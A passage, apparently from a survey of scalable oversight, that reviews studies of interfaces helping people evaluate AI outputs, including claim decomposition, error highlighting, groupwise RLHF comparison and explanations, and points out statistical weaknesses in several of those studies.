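An early proposal for applying decomposition to AI was recursive reward modelling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with an AI that learns to write fantasy novels from a user's feedback. Without help, the user would have to read an entire novel to give one piece of feedback. Helper AIs therefore summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the user judges the novel using their reports. Each helper's task is simpler than writing a novel and produces much less text, so people can train the helpers first, with ordinary feedback. Each new AI can then help the user judge a more capable one.

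The split has to cover every part of the evaluation. If no helper checks whether the ending makes sense, training won't reward the AI for writing sensible endings. Leike and colleagues suggested that one AI could propose a way to split the evaluation while another looks for aspects it leaves out. They left open whether a helper's mistakes grow as the chain gets longer. With each round, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation, and eventually the user is mostly deciding whether to trust the helpers. The paper set out a research direction and did not test the method.

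### Atomic claims

Leike and colleagues divided the evaluation by aspect, such as plot or grammar. Much of the later work divides the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) sets four conditions for an atomic claim: it cannot be split further without losing meaning, it contains enough information to avoid ambiguity, it is verifiable, and a reader can assess its truth without the surrounding sentences.

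Claims are hard to judge one at a time because most sentences depend on their neighbours. In a procedure from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a language model divides each sentence into claims, then replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, adds background that the text takes for granted, and checks that each claim is concrete enough to verify. Each addition makes the claim easier to understand on its own, but also longer and less atomic. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) discusses this as a conflict between isolating facts and restoring their context.

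### DxHF, an interface for comparing answers

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface for annotators who choose the more helpful of two AI answers. It begins by dividing each answer into sentences with standard software. GPT-4o then breaks each sentence into atomic claims, following a prompt meant to keep it from adding new words. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about an actor who, besides his acting roles, has written and directed two short films and is developing his first feature. It yields four claims:

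- he has acting roles
- he has written two short films
- he has directed two short films
- he is developing his feature debut

Even this simple split loses information. The original sentence suggests that he wrote and directed the same two films, but the separate claims would also be true if he had written two films and directed two others.

Next, another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The interface shows the most relevant claims in dark text and fades the others to lighter but still legible grey according to their scores. The shading does not show how confident a model is that a claim is true, so a false claim that directly answers the question can appear in the darkest text. The claims keep their original order unless the annotator sorts them by relevance.

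DxHF then looks for claims with similar meanings across the two answers. It draws a line between each pair and labels the line with a keyword from GPT-4o. Hovering over a keyword highlights both claims and the passages they came from. Hovering over a claim highlights its links and its counterparts in the other answer. A claim with no link may be missing from the other answer.

All of this is optional. Annotators start with the two full answers side by side and can press a "decompose" button to show the claims between them. They can hide the claims at any time.

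### Simulated annotators

Before recruiting people, Shi and colleagues simulated annotators on 50 pairs of answers. GPT-4o scored either whole answers or individual claims for helpfulness, from 0 to 1, and a formula turned the scores into choices:

P(annotator prefers A) = e^(β·s(A)) / (e^(β·s(A)) + e^(β·s(B)))

Here, s is an answer's score and β measures how consistently the annotator picks the answer with the higher score. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with each score multiplied by β. If A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5, an annotator with β = 0 picks A 50% of the time, one with β = 2 picks it about 60% of the time, and one with β = 10 picks it about 88% of the time.

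Shi and colleagues write that they averaged the claim scores to get a score for each answer, but the formula they print adds them up. The two methods can favour different answers:

| | Number of claims | Score of each claim | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Answer B | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

With β = 2, an annotator who averages picks A 60% of the time, while one who adds picks it 20% of the time. Adding favors answers with more claims, even if the extra claims are mediocre. The simulation left out pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, which limits this effect, but answers of similar length can still contain different numbers of claims.

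Adding claim scores also widens the gap between answers that make the same number of claims. If A and B have five claims each, their totals are 3.5 and 2.5. An annotator with β = 2 then picks A 88% of the time, the same rate as an annotator with β = 10 who averages the scores. So if the simulation used sums, the annotators who judged claims were in effect more consistent than those who judged whole answers, even if decomposition itself didn't help. That could help explain why every form of decomposition beat whole-answer judging when β was below 2. Shi and colleagues attribute the result to decomposition, which they say makes noisy decisions more reliable.

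### What happened when people used DxHF

In the main experiment, 160 people recruited online made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the ground truth 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03). Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Over 21 comparisons, that is about one extra match and six more minutes of work.

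When Shi and colleagues excluded people who gave their certainty the maximum rating, the gain among the remaining 138 was 6.4 percentage points. This fits the decomposition principle, which predicts the most benefit where people are least sure. But the support is weak because Shi and colleagues report no test of whether the gain differed between more and less certain people, and because participants rated their certainty after using an interface that may have affected it.

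"Accuracy" here means agreement with the crowd workers who had chosen the more helpful of two AI answers in the dataset used as ground truth. If those workers were misled by a fluent mistake, a DxHF user who noticed it and chose the other answer would be marked wrong. Nobody established which answers were correct, so a false acceptance rate cannot be calculated. The researchers also did not train a model to see whether the labels were more useful.

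Shi and colleagues also removed questions that called for specialist knowledge. They dropped recipes before the simulation, and before the experiment they dropped questions such as how a rock turns into a crystal. The experiment therefore tested whether decomposition helps people compare answers they can already understand, but not whether it helps them judge outputs beyond their expertise.

Only ten pairs of answers remained after this filtering, so the result may depend heavily on those particular pairs. The researchers varied the order of the two interfaces but do not describe swapping the pairs between interfaces, so one interface may have had easier pairs. They also excluded people who answered in under ten seconds, although they designed DxHF partly for annotators who rush.

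A follow-up study with 36 people compared the full interface with a version without links and a version without relevance shading. Participants' choices matched the ground truth in 72 of 108 judgments (66.7%) with the full version, 71 of 108 (65.7%) without links and 68 of 108 (about 63%) without shading. These results are far too close to show that either feature improved accuracy, though participants rated the full version as the most useful. Every version had links, shading or both, so neither study with people shows how much splitting the text into claims helps by itself.

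### Checking an AI's work step by step

Mathematical solutions already come in steps, and an evaluator's judgment of them can be clearly right or wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates whether AI answers to competition-style problems were correct. Half of the answers in the set were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The gap is about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that the working hurt, and there is no sign that it helped. These students could often solve the problems themselves, so the working added little.

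How an interface presents the steps may matter more. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text, and 80.6% with a version that showed one step at a time, with colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem alongside. Accuracy was 82.5% with a version that turned the steps into code-like lines and 85.6% with one that turned them into a diagram.

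These percentages are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten solutions that each student saw contained a planted error. Someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. Students' accuracy at naming the faulty step is more convincing, because no one could achieve it by rejecting everything. It was 66.1% with plain text and 79.3% with the one-step-at-a-time version. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides very little evidence about false rejections, and an interface that only made people more suspicious would also have done well at spotting errors.

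When an AI analyzes data, it often makes choices the user never asked for. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) gave 18 people tasks such as finding the five top-rated Nivea products in a dataset. Without guidance, the AI missed Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the ratings. The study compared three interfaces. The first split the work into steps, each showing the matching code and the AI's assumptions, which users could edit. The second split it into three phases (assumptions, plan and code), and the third was an ordinary chat.

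Participants said that both divided versions made checking easier, but in 31 of 108 attempts they declared the task finished while errors remained: 13 with the chat, 10 with the three phases and 8 with the steps. The trend favours smaller steps, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.61). Participants were probably more alert than people are at work, because they knew that their job was to find the AI's mistakes, and the researchers had chosen tasks that the AI always got wrong.

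*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) splits both an AI's answers and the scientific papers behind them into claims, then matches the two. The interface marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Marking omissions is unusual, and it is valuable because splitting the answer alone can't reveal what it left out.

Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text using both PaperTrail, which breaks text down claim by claim, and an ordinary interface with citations. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its text any more. Some found the extra information cluttered, especially under time pressure. The study measured reliance by how much people edited, which doesn't show whether they fixed the right things.

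### Errors in the splitting

All of these interfaces depend on a model that divides the text faithfully. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on checking AI answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 splits. Eleven (9%) had faults. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a compound statement partly unsplit, two left a reference such as a pronoun unresolved, and one produced an uninformative claim. Most of the faults were minor, and correcting them barely changed the system's scores. But at that rate, if the faults are independent, an answer with ten passages to split has about a 60% chance of at least one faulty split.

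Splitting too finely can remove the words that limit a claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) found that a common method often weakens expressions of uncertainty and attributions to a source. For example, "According to the manufacturer, the drug may relieve pain" could become "The drug relieves pain", which is a bolder claim. An evaluator could then reject a claim the AI never made. Splitting too coarsely can hide unsupported parts of a claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes an automated checker that accepted statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

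How a text is split into claims can also change the verdict on it. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), the same AI-written biographies received different scores for factual accuracy depending on how the researchers split them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved automated checking when each part came with its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. Otherwise, splitting made no difference or made the results worse. Both studies concern automated checkers. People who can see the original text next to the claims may notice a bad split if they compare the two.

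*CREDENCE* describes two rules for combining the verdicts. Under majority voting, a statement passes if most of its parts are judged true, even if one is false. A stricter rule rejects the statement if any part is judged false. This makes more sense for something like a list of drug doses, but a correct answer fails if the evaluator gets even one claim wrong. If an evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, a completely correct answer with 20 claims will pass only 36% of the time.

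### True claims that mislead together

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, whose partner Mike was violent. They broke up, and Amy later went out with John. A retelling that starts with Amy going out with John makes it look as if she provoked the violence. Every event in the retelling happened, so checking them one at a time finds no errors.

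Zheng and colleagues produced many such texts by taking accurate summaries of books and television episodes, shuffling the events, and having a model write them up in the new order. They then measured how often a checker rated the accurate summary above the misleading one, so guessing would score 50%. A checker that used GPT-4o-mini to verify atomic facts scored 50.5%, while the same model scored 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once. A new checker that also compared the order of events with the source did better than earlier methods that checked texts piece by piece. Nobody has run this test on people using an interface like DxHF, but DxHF's option to sort claims by relevance would remove the original order, which readers need to spot the deception.

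True statements can mislead in ways other than their order. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content more broadly, as factually correct content whose implied meaning is false or unsupported. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that splitting a text into claims can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. For example, a summary of a drug trial might correctly report that most patients improved but omit that just as many improved on a placebo. An evaluator who judged each claim in the summary separately would find nothing false. PaperTrail's list of omitted claims could reveal the omission, but only if the placebo result appears in one of the papers it has processed.

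Some qualities belong to a text as a whole. An apology can contain all the right statements and still sound cold, and an argument can consist of reasonable sentences that don't add up to a conclusion. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. One participant liked the detailed comparison but warned that people might stop reading the answers in full and miss the overall impression. The interface always shows the original text but doesn't require annotators to read it before they choose.

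## Visual displays for comparing outputs and marking doubtful parts

Splitting an answer into claims makes each judgment smaller, but evaluators who can't check everything still have to choose where to look. Visual displays can help them choose. Some arrange many outputs by similarity so that people can compare whole groups at once, and others mark the parts of a single output that are most likely to be wrong.

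### Five stages between the model and the evaluator

The five stages of Shi's reference model form a pipeline from the AI's outputs to the evaluator's feedback. He adapted it from older models of how software turns data into charts. Shi describes what each stage is for, and the same breakdown helps to locate failures:

| Stage | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data sampling | The system chooses which outputs to show | Rare but serious failures never appear |
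| Visual transformation | Software turns raw outputs into a form that is easier to judge, such as claims or clusters | The new form loses information or puts unlike things together |
| Interactive display | The interface shows the new form and links it to the raw outputs | The decisive detail is one click away and nobody opens it |
| Analysis and interaction | The evaluator explores and compares | The evaluator looks only at easy or familiar cases |
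| Feedback | The interface converts choices into training data | The conversion multiplies mistakes or discards the evaluator's reasons |

Later stages can't make up for bad sampling. If a robot falls in 2% of attempts and the interface shows 50 at random, there is a 36% chance that none includes a fall. In that case, even an evaluator who judged all 50 perfectly would not learn that the robot falls.

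Shi used the model to compare six interfaces. Three, including the one for InstructGPT, have no interactive display, so annotators see raw clips or text and make a choice. Of the three interfaces for text, only DxHF transforms the text before showing it; its display has faded claims and connecting lines.

### Comparing groups of behaviours

The simplest of the six comes from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues that helped establish RLHF. An annotator watches two short clips of a simulated robot and presses a key to choose the better one, with other keys for "tie" and "can't tell". Each choice is easy, but teaching a robot to walk forward took more than 700 of them. Annotators also have no overview of the robot's behaviour and can't choose which clips to compare.

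Visual cluster ranking, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives an overview of a robot's attempts by showing moments from them as dots on a scatter plot. The plot uses t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar items close together. Hovering over a dot brings up an image. The annotator draws loops around clusters of dots and types in their order from best to worst. But each dot is a single moment, and a still image of a tilted robot can't show whether it is falling or getting up.

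*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a display for comparing whole sequences of movement. The software stores each sequence as a series of numbers, such as joint angles. Two robots may make the same movement at different speeds, so the software measures similarity with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses sequences until matching movements line up. It then merges the most similar sequences into small groups and repeatedly merges those into larger ones.

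A radial chart shows the result as rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, and segments further out stand for larger groups. Clicking a segment loads the group's videos. The annotator places two groups side by side, removes any videos that don't belong, and picks the group that comes closer to the desired behaviour. Lines across the middle mark past comparisons and suggested new ones. The chart leaves out the reward models' predicted scores because they could influence the annotator.

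Kompatscher and colleagues tested t-SNE and rejected it, although Shi's later summary describes the clusters as based on it. Over ten test cases, Kompatscher and colleagues' own method produced groups whose members had more similar true rewards (p = 0.0016).

The suggestions come from three reward models that start from different random settings. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score for a pair of groups is

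score = disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups)

"Disagreement" means how much the three models' predictions vary. Suppose it is 0.6 between two groups and 0.2 within them, and the groups contain six and four videos. The size ratio is 1.5, so the score is 0.6 / (1.5 × 0.2) = 2. The system suggests the pair with the highest score, which favours groups of similar size with high disagreement between them and low disagreement within them.

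Each comparison produces as many labelled pairs as the larger group has members, so groups of six and four produce six pairs. Visual cluster ranking would use all 24 possible pairs. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried that, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

The researchers first tested the method with simulated annotators on six tasks. They report a gain of 69.34% over pairwise comparison in the robots' final reward, which is probably a difference of about 0.69 on a rescaled reward rather than a 69.34% increase. Before comparing the methods, they rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results spanned a range of 1. The reported gains of 41.3% for comparing groups and 28.04% for letting the annotator choose the groups add up to exactly 69.34%, which suggests that all three figures are differences on that scale.

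The simulated annotator also had an unrealistic advantage, because it chose groups by their true average reward, which real annotators have to estimate by watching. When every method received the same number of labels, the lead over pairwise comparison was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Ten people who work with reinforcement learning then used both interfaces, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each. They taught a one-legged robot to move to the right, preferring the attempt that got higher if two were roughly tied. The group display produced 86.7% more labels than the pairwise display, and 10.8% of its labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Robots trained with the group display earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, but the study was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

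One group comparison yields several labels, so 86.7% more labels doesn't mean that people made 86.7% more judgments. It also means that one careless judgment can produce several wrong labels. Participants rated the group display as more efficient and more useful but harder to use, and the participant who trained the best robot found it more mentally demanding.

The study gives reasonable evidence that people can give more feedback this way without making more mistakes. It provides little evidence about harder judgments, because it is easy to see which robot moved further to the right. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours at a time and doubt that the chart would work for the much larger range of outputs from a language model.

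### Three signals that a passage may be wrong

A display can highlight the parts of a single long answer that most need checking. This requires a signal of where errors are likely, and researchers have tried three main ones.

The first is token probability. A language model writes one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An interface can highlight tokens that the model gave a low probability. OpenAI's Playground, an early website for trying out its models, offered this as an option.

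However, the probability applies to the model's choice of words, which is only loosely related to whether a statement is true. Suppose a model is certain to write that a man plays football, but equally likely to call him a "footballer" or a "football player". Each wording has a probability of 50%, although both would be correct. Probabilities can also be low when a model names a new variable in a program, because many names would work. Conversely, a model that has learned an outdated fact may repeat it with high probability.

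The second signal is agreement across repeated samples. Asked three times about someone called Rodrigo, a model might describe him as a footballer for Manchester City, a footballer for Atlético Madrid and a Costa Rican actor. The contradictions suggest that the model lacks reliable information about him. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that finds such contradictions automatically. It generates extra answers to the same request and splits the main answer into atomic claims. It then turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?", and looks for the reply in every other answer. It treats replies that imply each other, such as "Spanish" and "from Spain", as the same, so most differences in wording don't count as contradictions.

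The interface draws a small bar above each keyword. Blue shows the share of samples that support it, orange shows the share that contradict it, and any empty space shows the share that don't mention it. Clicking the bar lists the alternatives, and users can edit the text to see whether the new version has more support. In earlier interviews, participants had compared samples by hand, and one said that three was the most they could manage.

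Ten people used *RELIC* to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the plastic pink flamingo. They found it fairly easy to use (5.7 out of 7) but felt less confident using it (4.6). Some deleted any claim that most samples left out, while others kept such claims if no sample contradicted them. Two people sensibly replaced Featherstone's supposed birthplace with "Massachusetts", because all the alternatives were in that state. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether *RELIC* helped people remove more errors. Cheng and colleagues also warn that a model can be consistently wrong.

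The third signal comes from a separate model that learns from past edits and marks the parts users are likely to correct or delete. This is closer to what users want to know than the other two signals, but it depends on people having noticed similar errors before.

### Marking doubtful code

Highlighting possible errors is older than generative AI. In a handwriting recognition experiment by Lank and colleagues, highlighting misread words slowed users down and reduced the number of errors they left in the text. The misread words in that experiment were known in advance. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlights also help when the errors have to be predicted.

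Thirty programmers at a technology company worked on three short Python tasks, with ten minutes for each. Each task came with a faulty solution by OpenAI's Codex model. One solution had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text, just over 200 characters in total.

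| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no benefit. It often drew attention to correct code, such as the start of a function or the word "return". Programmers were significantly faster when predicted edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were, though only marginally faster than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance (p = 0.145), although they look large.

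To predict edits, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked other programmers to fix the same faulty solutions, then highlighted the tokens that at least four out of six had changed. These highlights were close to an answer key, so the experiment shows what very accurate highlighting might achieve. A general version would have to learn from large records of programmers' edits and would probably be less accurate.

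Even this marker missed one of the two errors in a solution that was supposed to convert numbers to base 7. The solution added an extra zero to every result, and the marker highlighted only that zero. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests that participants could run, but the code still failed in one unusual case that those tests didn't cover. The programmers whose edits produced the highlights had used tests too, which may be why the marker missed the second error.

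### Spending a limited number of checks

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more common problem of having a long answer and only enough time to check parts of it. The system scores words, sentences and longer passages by how likely they are to be wrong. The scores come from a model trained on 7,059 labelled examples, using token probabilities and related measures. The system also marks possible contradictions within the text. A side panel lists the marked parts in order of priority, and clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

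Eighteen regular users of AI, aged 18 to 26, prepared background material for an imaginary teammate. They had five verification credits for each answer. With each credit they could, for example, open a Wikipedia page, ask another model or ask the original model again. Everyone used U-Lens for one answer and a simpler display for another. The simpler display labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high.

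| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on parts without an error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgments about the parts checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. U-Lens helped people direct their checks to real errors, and participants found the task less demanding.

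Participants had more trouble confirming the errors. With U-Lens, about 97% of the parts they checked contained an error, so calling every part wrong would have been correct 97% of the time. Participants were correct 72.5% of the time, so in about a quarter of their checks they failed to confirm a real error. Some of these cases may have been justified uncertainty, because participants could also answer that a part was unverifiable.

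The averages still suggest that participants found more errors with U-Lens than with support labels. They correctly identified at least 3.5 errors per answer with U-Lens and at most about 3.1 with support labels. The second figure is an upper limit because participants using support labels made only 3.1 correct judgments in total, some of which probably concerned parts without errors.

These numbers warrant caution. An average of 1.75 wasted checks is impossible with 18 people, because the total would be 31.5 checks. This and several other averages fit 16 people, but Mei and colleagues don't mention excluding anyone.

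The comparison also favoured U-Lens because the simpler display relied on weaker scores. Given one wrong part and one correct part, the scoring model ranks the wrong one as more doubtful 72.6% of the time across all the kinds of text it scores, but only 65% of the time for whole sentences, the only parts the simpler display labelled. Better scores could explain some of the improvement that Mei and colleagues attribute to the list and the explanations.

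### From an overview to the original sentence

U-Lens directs people to particular passages, whereas *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lets users work down from a summary of the evidence to the sentence it came from. VArify answers questions about food and health using FoodAtlas, a database of linked facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. An answer can be wrong because the AI misreports the facts it retrieved, because it retrieved the wrong ones, or because the database contains a mistake.

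The team first tried a chatbot with tables of the retrieved facts beside it and planted some errors. Five graduate students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for matching entries. One student was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information."

VArify therefore shows the evidence first. To see the answer, users must tick a box confirming that they have reviewed a short summary of the retrieved facts. Beside the summary, a diagram arranges diseases, chemicals and foods in three columns. It starts with broad groups, which users can expand into individual items and the links between them. Selecting an item opens a card with the sentences from scientific papers that its links come from. Users can also correct a faulty search and generate a new answer.

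Six food scientists tried the system for about an hour each. One of them doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a chemical found in turmeric, and opened the source. The source described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. The same participant wondered why so few foods had a link to heart disease and found that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a much narrower condition. Correcting the search brought up more results.

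A reader of the finished answer would struggle to trace these errors, but catching them also required expertise. Someone who saw nothing odd about curcumin in blueberries would have had no reason to open the card. The tick box worked less well. Two participants sometimes overlooked it, and one of them found the delay confusing. Lee and colleagues did not count how many errors people found, and they do not claim that the design improves verification.

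They also decided against displaying a single certainty score. The system calculates how closely a name in the question matches one in the database, for example, but this measures only how similar the spelling is. "Heart disease" and "pulmonary heart disease" are similar as text, so a high score would have made the faulty search look reliable.

### When unmarked text looks safe

All markers miss some errors, and the benefit of a marker depends on what readers do with the text it leaves unmarked. Suppose an answer contains 100 statements, ten of which are wrong, and a marker highlights 21 statements, including seven of the errors. If readers check every highlighted statement and recognise 90% of the errors there, they catch 6.3 of the ten errors on average.

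| | Errors caught without the marker | With the marker, ignoring other text | With the marker, reading other text as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried reader, who normally catches 30% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Careful reader, who normally catches 80% | 8.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

If both readers stop checking unmarked text, the hurried one catches twice as many errors as before, while the careful one catches fewer. With these numbers, the marker harms anyone who would have found more than 63% of the errors without it. An experiment with hurried participants could therefore show a clear benefit, while professionals who used to read everything could see no benefit or do worse.

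Ignoring unmarked text can still be reasonable under the cost rule. In the example, 3.8% of the unmarked statements are wrong, compared with 10% of all statements. The consultant's check costs £5 and exposes an error 60% of the time. If an error would cost £100, checking a random statement without the marker is worth £6, but checking an unmarked one is worth only about £2.30. If an error would cost £600, checking an unmarked statement is worth almost £14, so continuing to check is worthwhile.

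The 70% in this example is close to what current systems achieve. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a language model as a detector of unsupported passages, and the model marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages (74.9%). The true figure may be higher, because an AI reviewer attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes by the people who labelled the passages. Excluding those misses would raise the detection rate to about 89%. But the test counted any overlap as a success. When the detector marked too little, it fell short by 31 words on average, so a reader who checks only the highlighted words could still miss the error.

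One participant in the U-Lens study said they had not read the unmarked parts very carefully, and another said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A third spent extra time looking for problems the system hadn't marked. Thirteen of the 18 participants also said that U-Lens had drawn their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct. The study didn't measure how many errors remained in the unmarked text, so it can't show which effect was larger.

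Highlights meant to show support can also mislead. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts in a question and then the places where its reasoning uses them. Participants had up to two minutes to judge each answer to a maths or reading problem. The highlights helped them recognise correct answers faster and more accurately, but also made them more likely to believe wrong ones. A solution can use every fact in the question and still be wrong, for example by adding two numbers that it should have subtracted.

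Mei and colleagues suggest that interfaces should state what the system has and hasn't checked, and let users switch between reviewing the marked parts and reviewing the full text. An interface could also ask users to check a few unmarked statements chosen at random. In the example above, each check would have less than a 4% chance of finding an error, so a few checks would do little to improve any one answer. But the results from hundreds of answers would show how many errors the marker misses.

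Highlighting cannot mark information that is missing from the display. Some of the food scientists noticed that VArify's evidence lacked doses and concentrations, without which a link between a chemical and a disease means little, but they noticed because they knew such figures mattered. Users who have never heard of the missing information cannot tell from the display or their own knowledge that anything is absent. Lee and colleagues call these cases "unknown unknowns", and their system cannot reveal them.

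## Explanations and source passages

A highlight shows people where an error might be, but they still have to decide whether the highlighted text is wrong. To help them decide, AI systems commonly offer explanations, in which a model gives reasons for an answer, and sources, which may be links to documents or passages copied from them.

Researchers have given two accounts of what explanations do. In the first, an explanation helps people only if it makes the answer easier to check. In the second, the presence of an explanation makes people trust the answer more, whether or not the answer is right. The two accounts differ most over explanations that are hard to check. People who get such an explanation should approve about as many wrong answers as people who get none under the first account, and more under the second.

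### Explanations as a reason to trust

By 2020, several experiments had found that people make more accurate decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was always more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people working alone classified hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive with 51% accuracy, the AI alone with 87%, and the two together with 75%. An explanation that only persuaded people to agree with the AI would also have raised their accuracy.

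Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to test whether explanations improved people's judgment or only persuaded them to agree with the AI. Participants decided whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. One version showed the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also explained the recommendation, using highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

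On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the recommendation reached 88%. No explanation, even one written by a person, improved accuracy significantly over the confidence figure alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

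The book reviews were an exception, because explanations made people about 5% more accurate on the ones that the AI got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and the software told them after each review whether they were right, so they saw the AI make obvious mistakes. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered logic questions. Explanations therefore don't always persuade people to agree with the AI, at least when they know the task well and get quick feedback.

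### Explanations as a cheaper check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong kind of explanation. Checking a written argument about a passage, for example, can take as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. So they designed a task in which they could vary the effort. Participants had to find the real exit of a maze among four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some versions also showed the AI's path to that exit, and the path went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

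The drawn path reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving a 50 by 50 maze unaided takes a long time, and checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is much quicker.

Later experiments varied how easy the explanation was to check. Some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted about as many wrong exits as people who got no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

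These results fit the rule that people check when the expected benefit is worth the effort. A drawn path makes checking easier, the blue colour makes a check more likely to find the error, and a larger bonus means people lose more by making a mistake. The written directions are the best evidence against the idea that any explanation raises trust, because they were hard to use, yet people approved no more errors with them than without an explanation.

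But the experiment was designed to keep participants' trust in the AI from affecting the result. The researchers gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and reminded participants that they could reject them. Every wrong answer in the mazes also came with a visible error, whereas a language model can explain a wrong answer in a paragraph with no visible error.

Fok and Weld (2023) argued more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. The form of the explanation matters much less. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the highlight is enough to verify the answer. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the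 reviewer might go on to call the film terrible.

An explanation can also support only part of a verdict. If a drawn path goes through a wall, that route fails, but another route to the same exit might exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't help much. Fok and Weld expected that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

One paper classified the explanations used in 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five tasks, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, people working with the AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three, they did better than either alone, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

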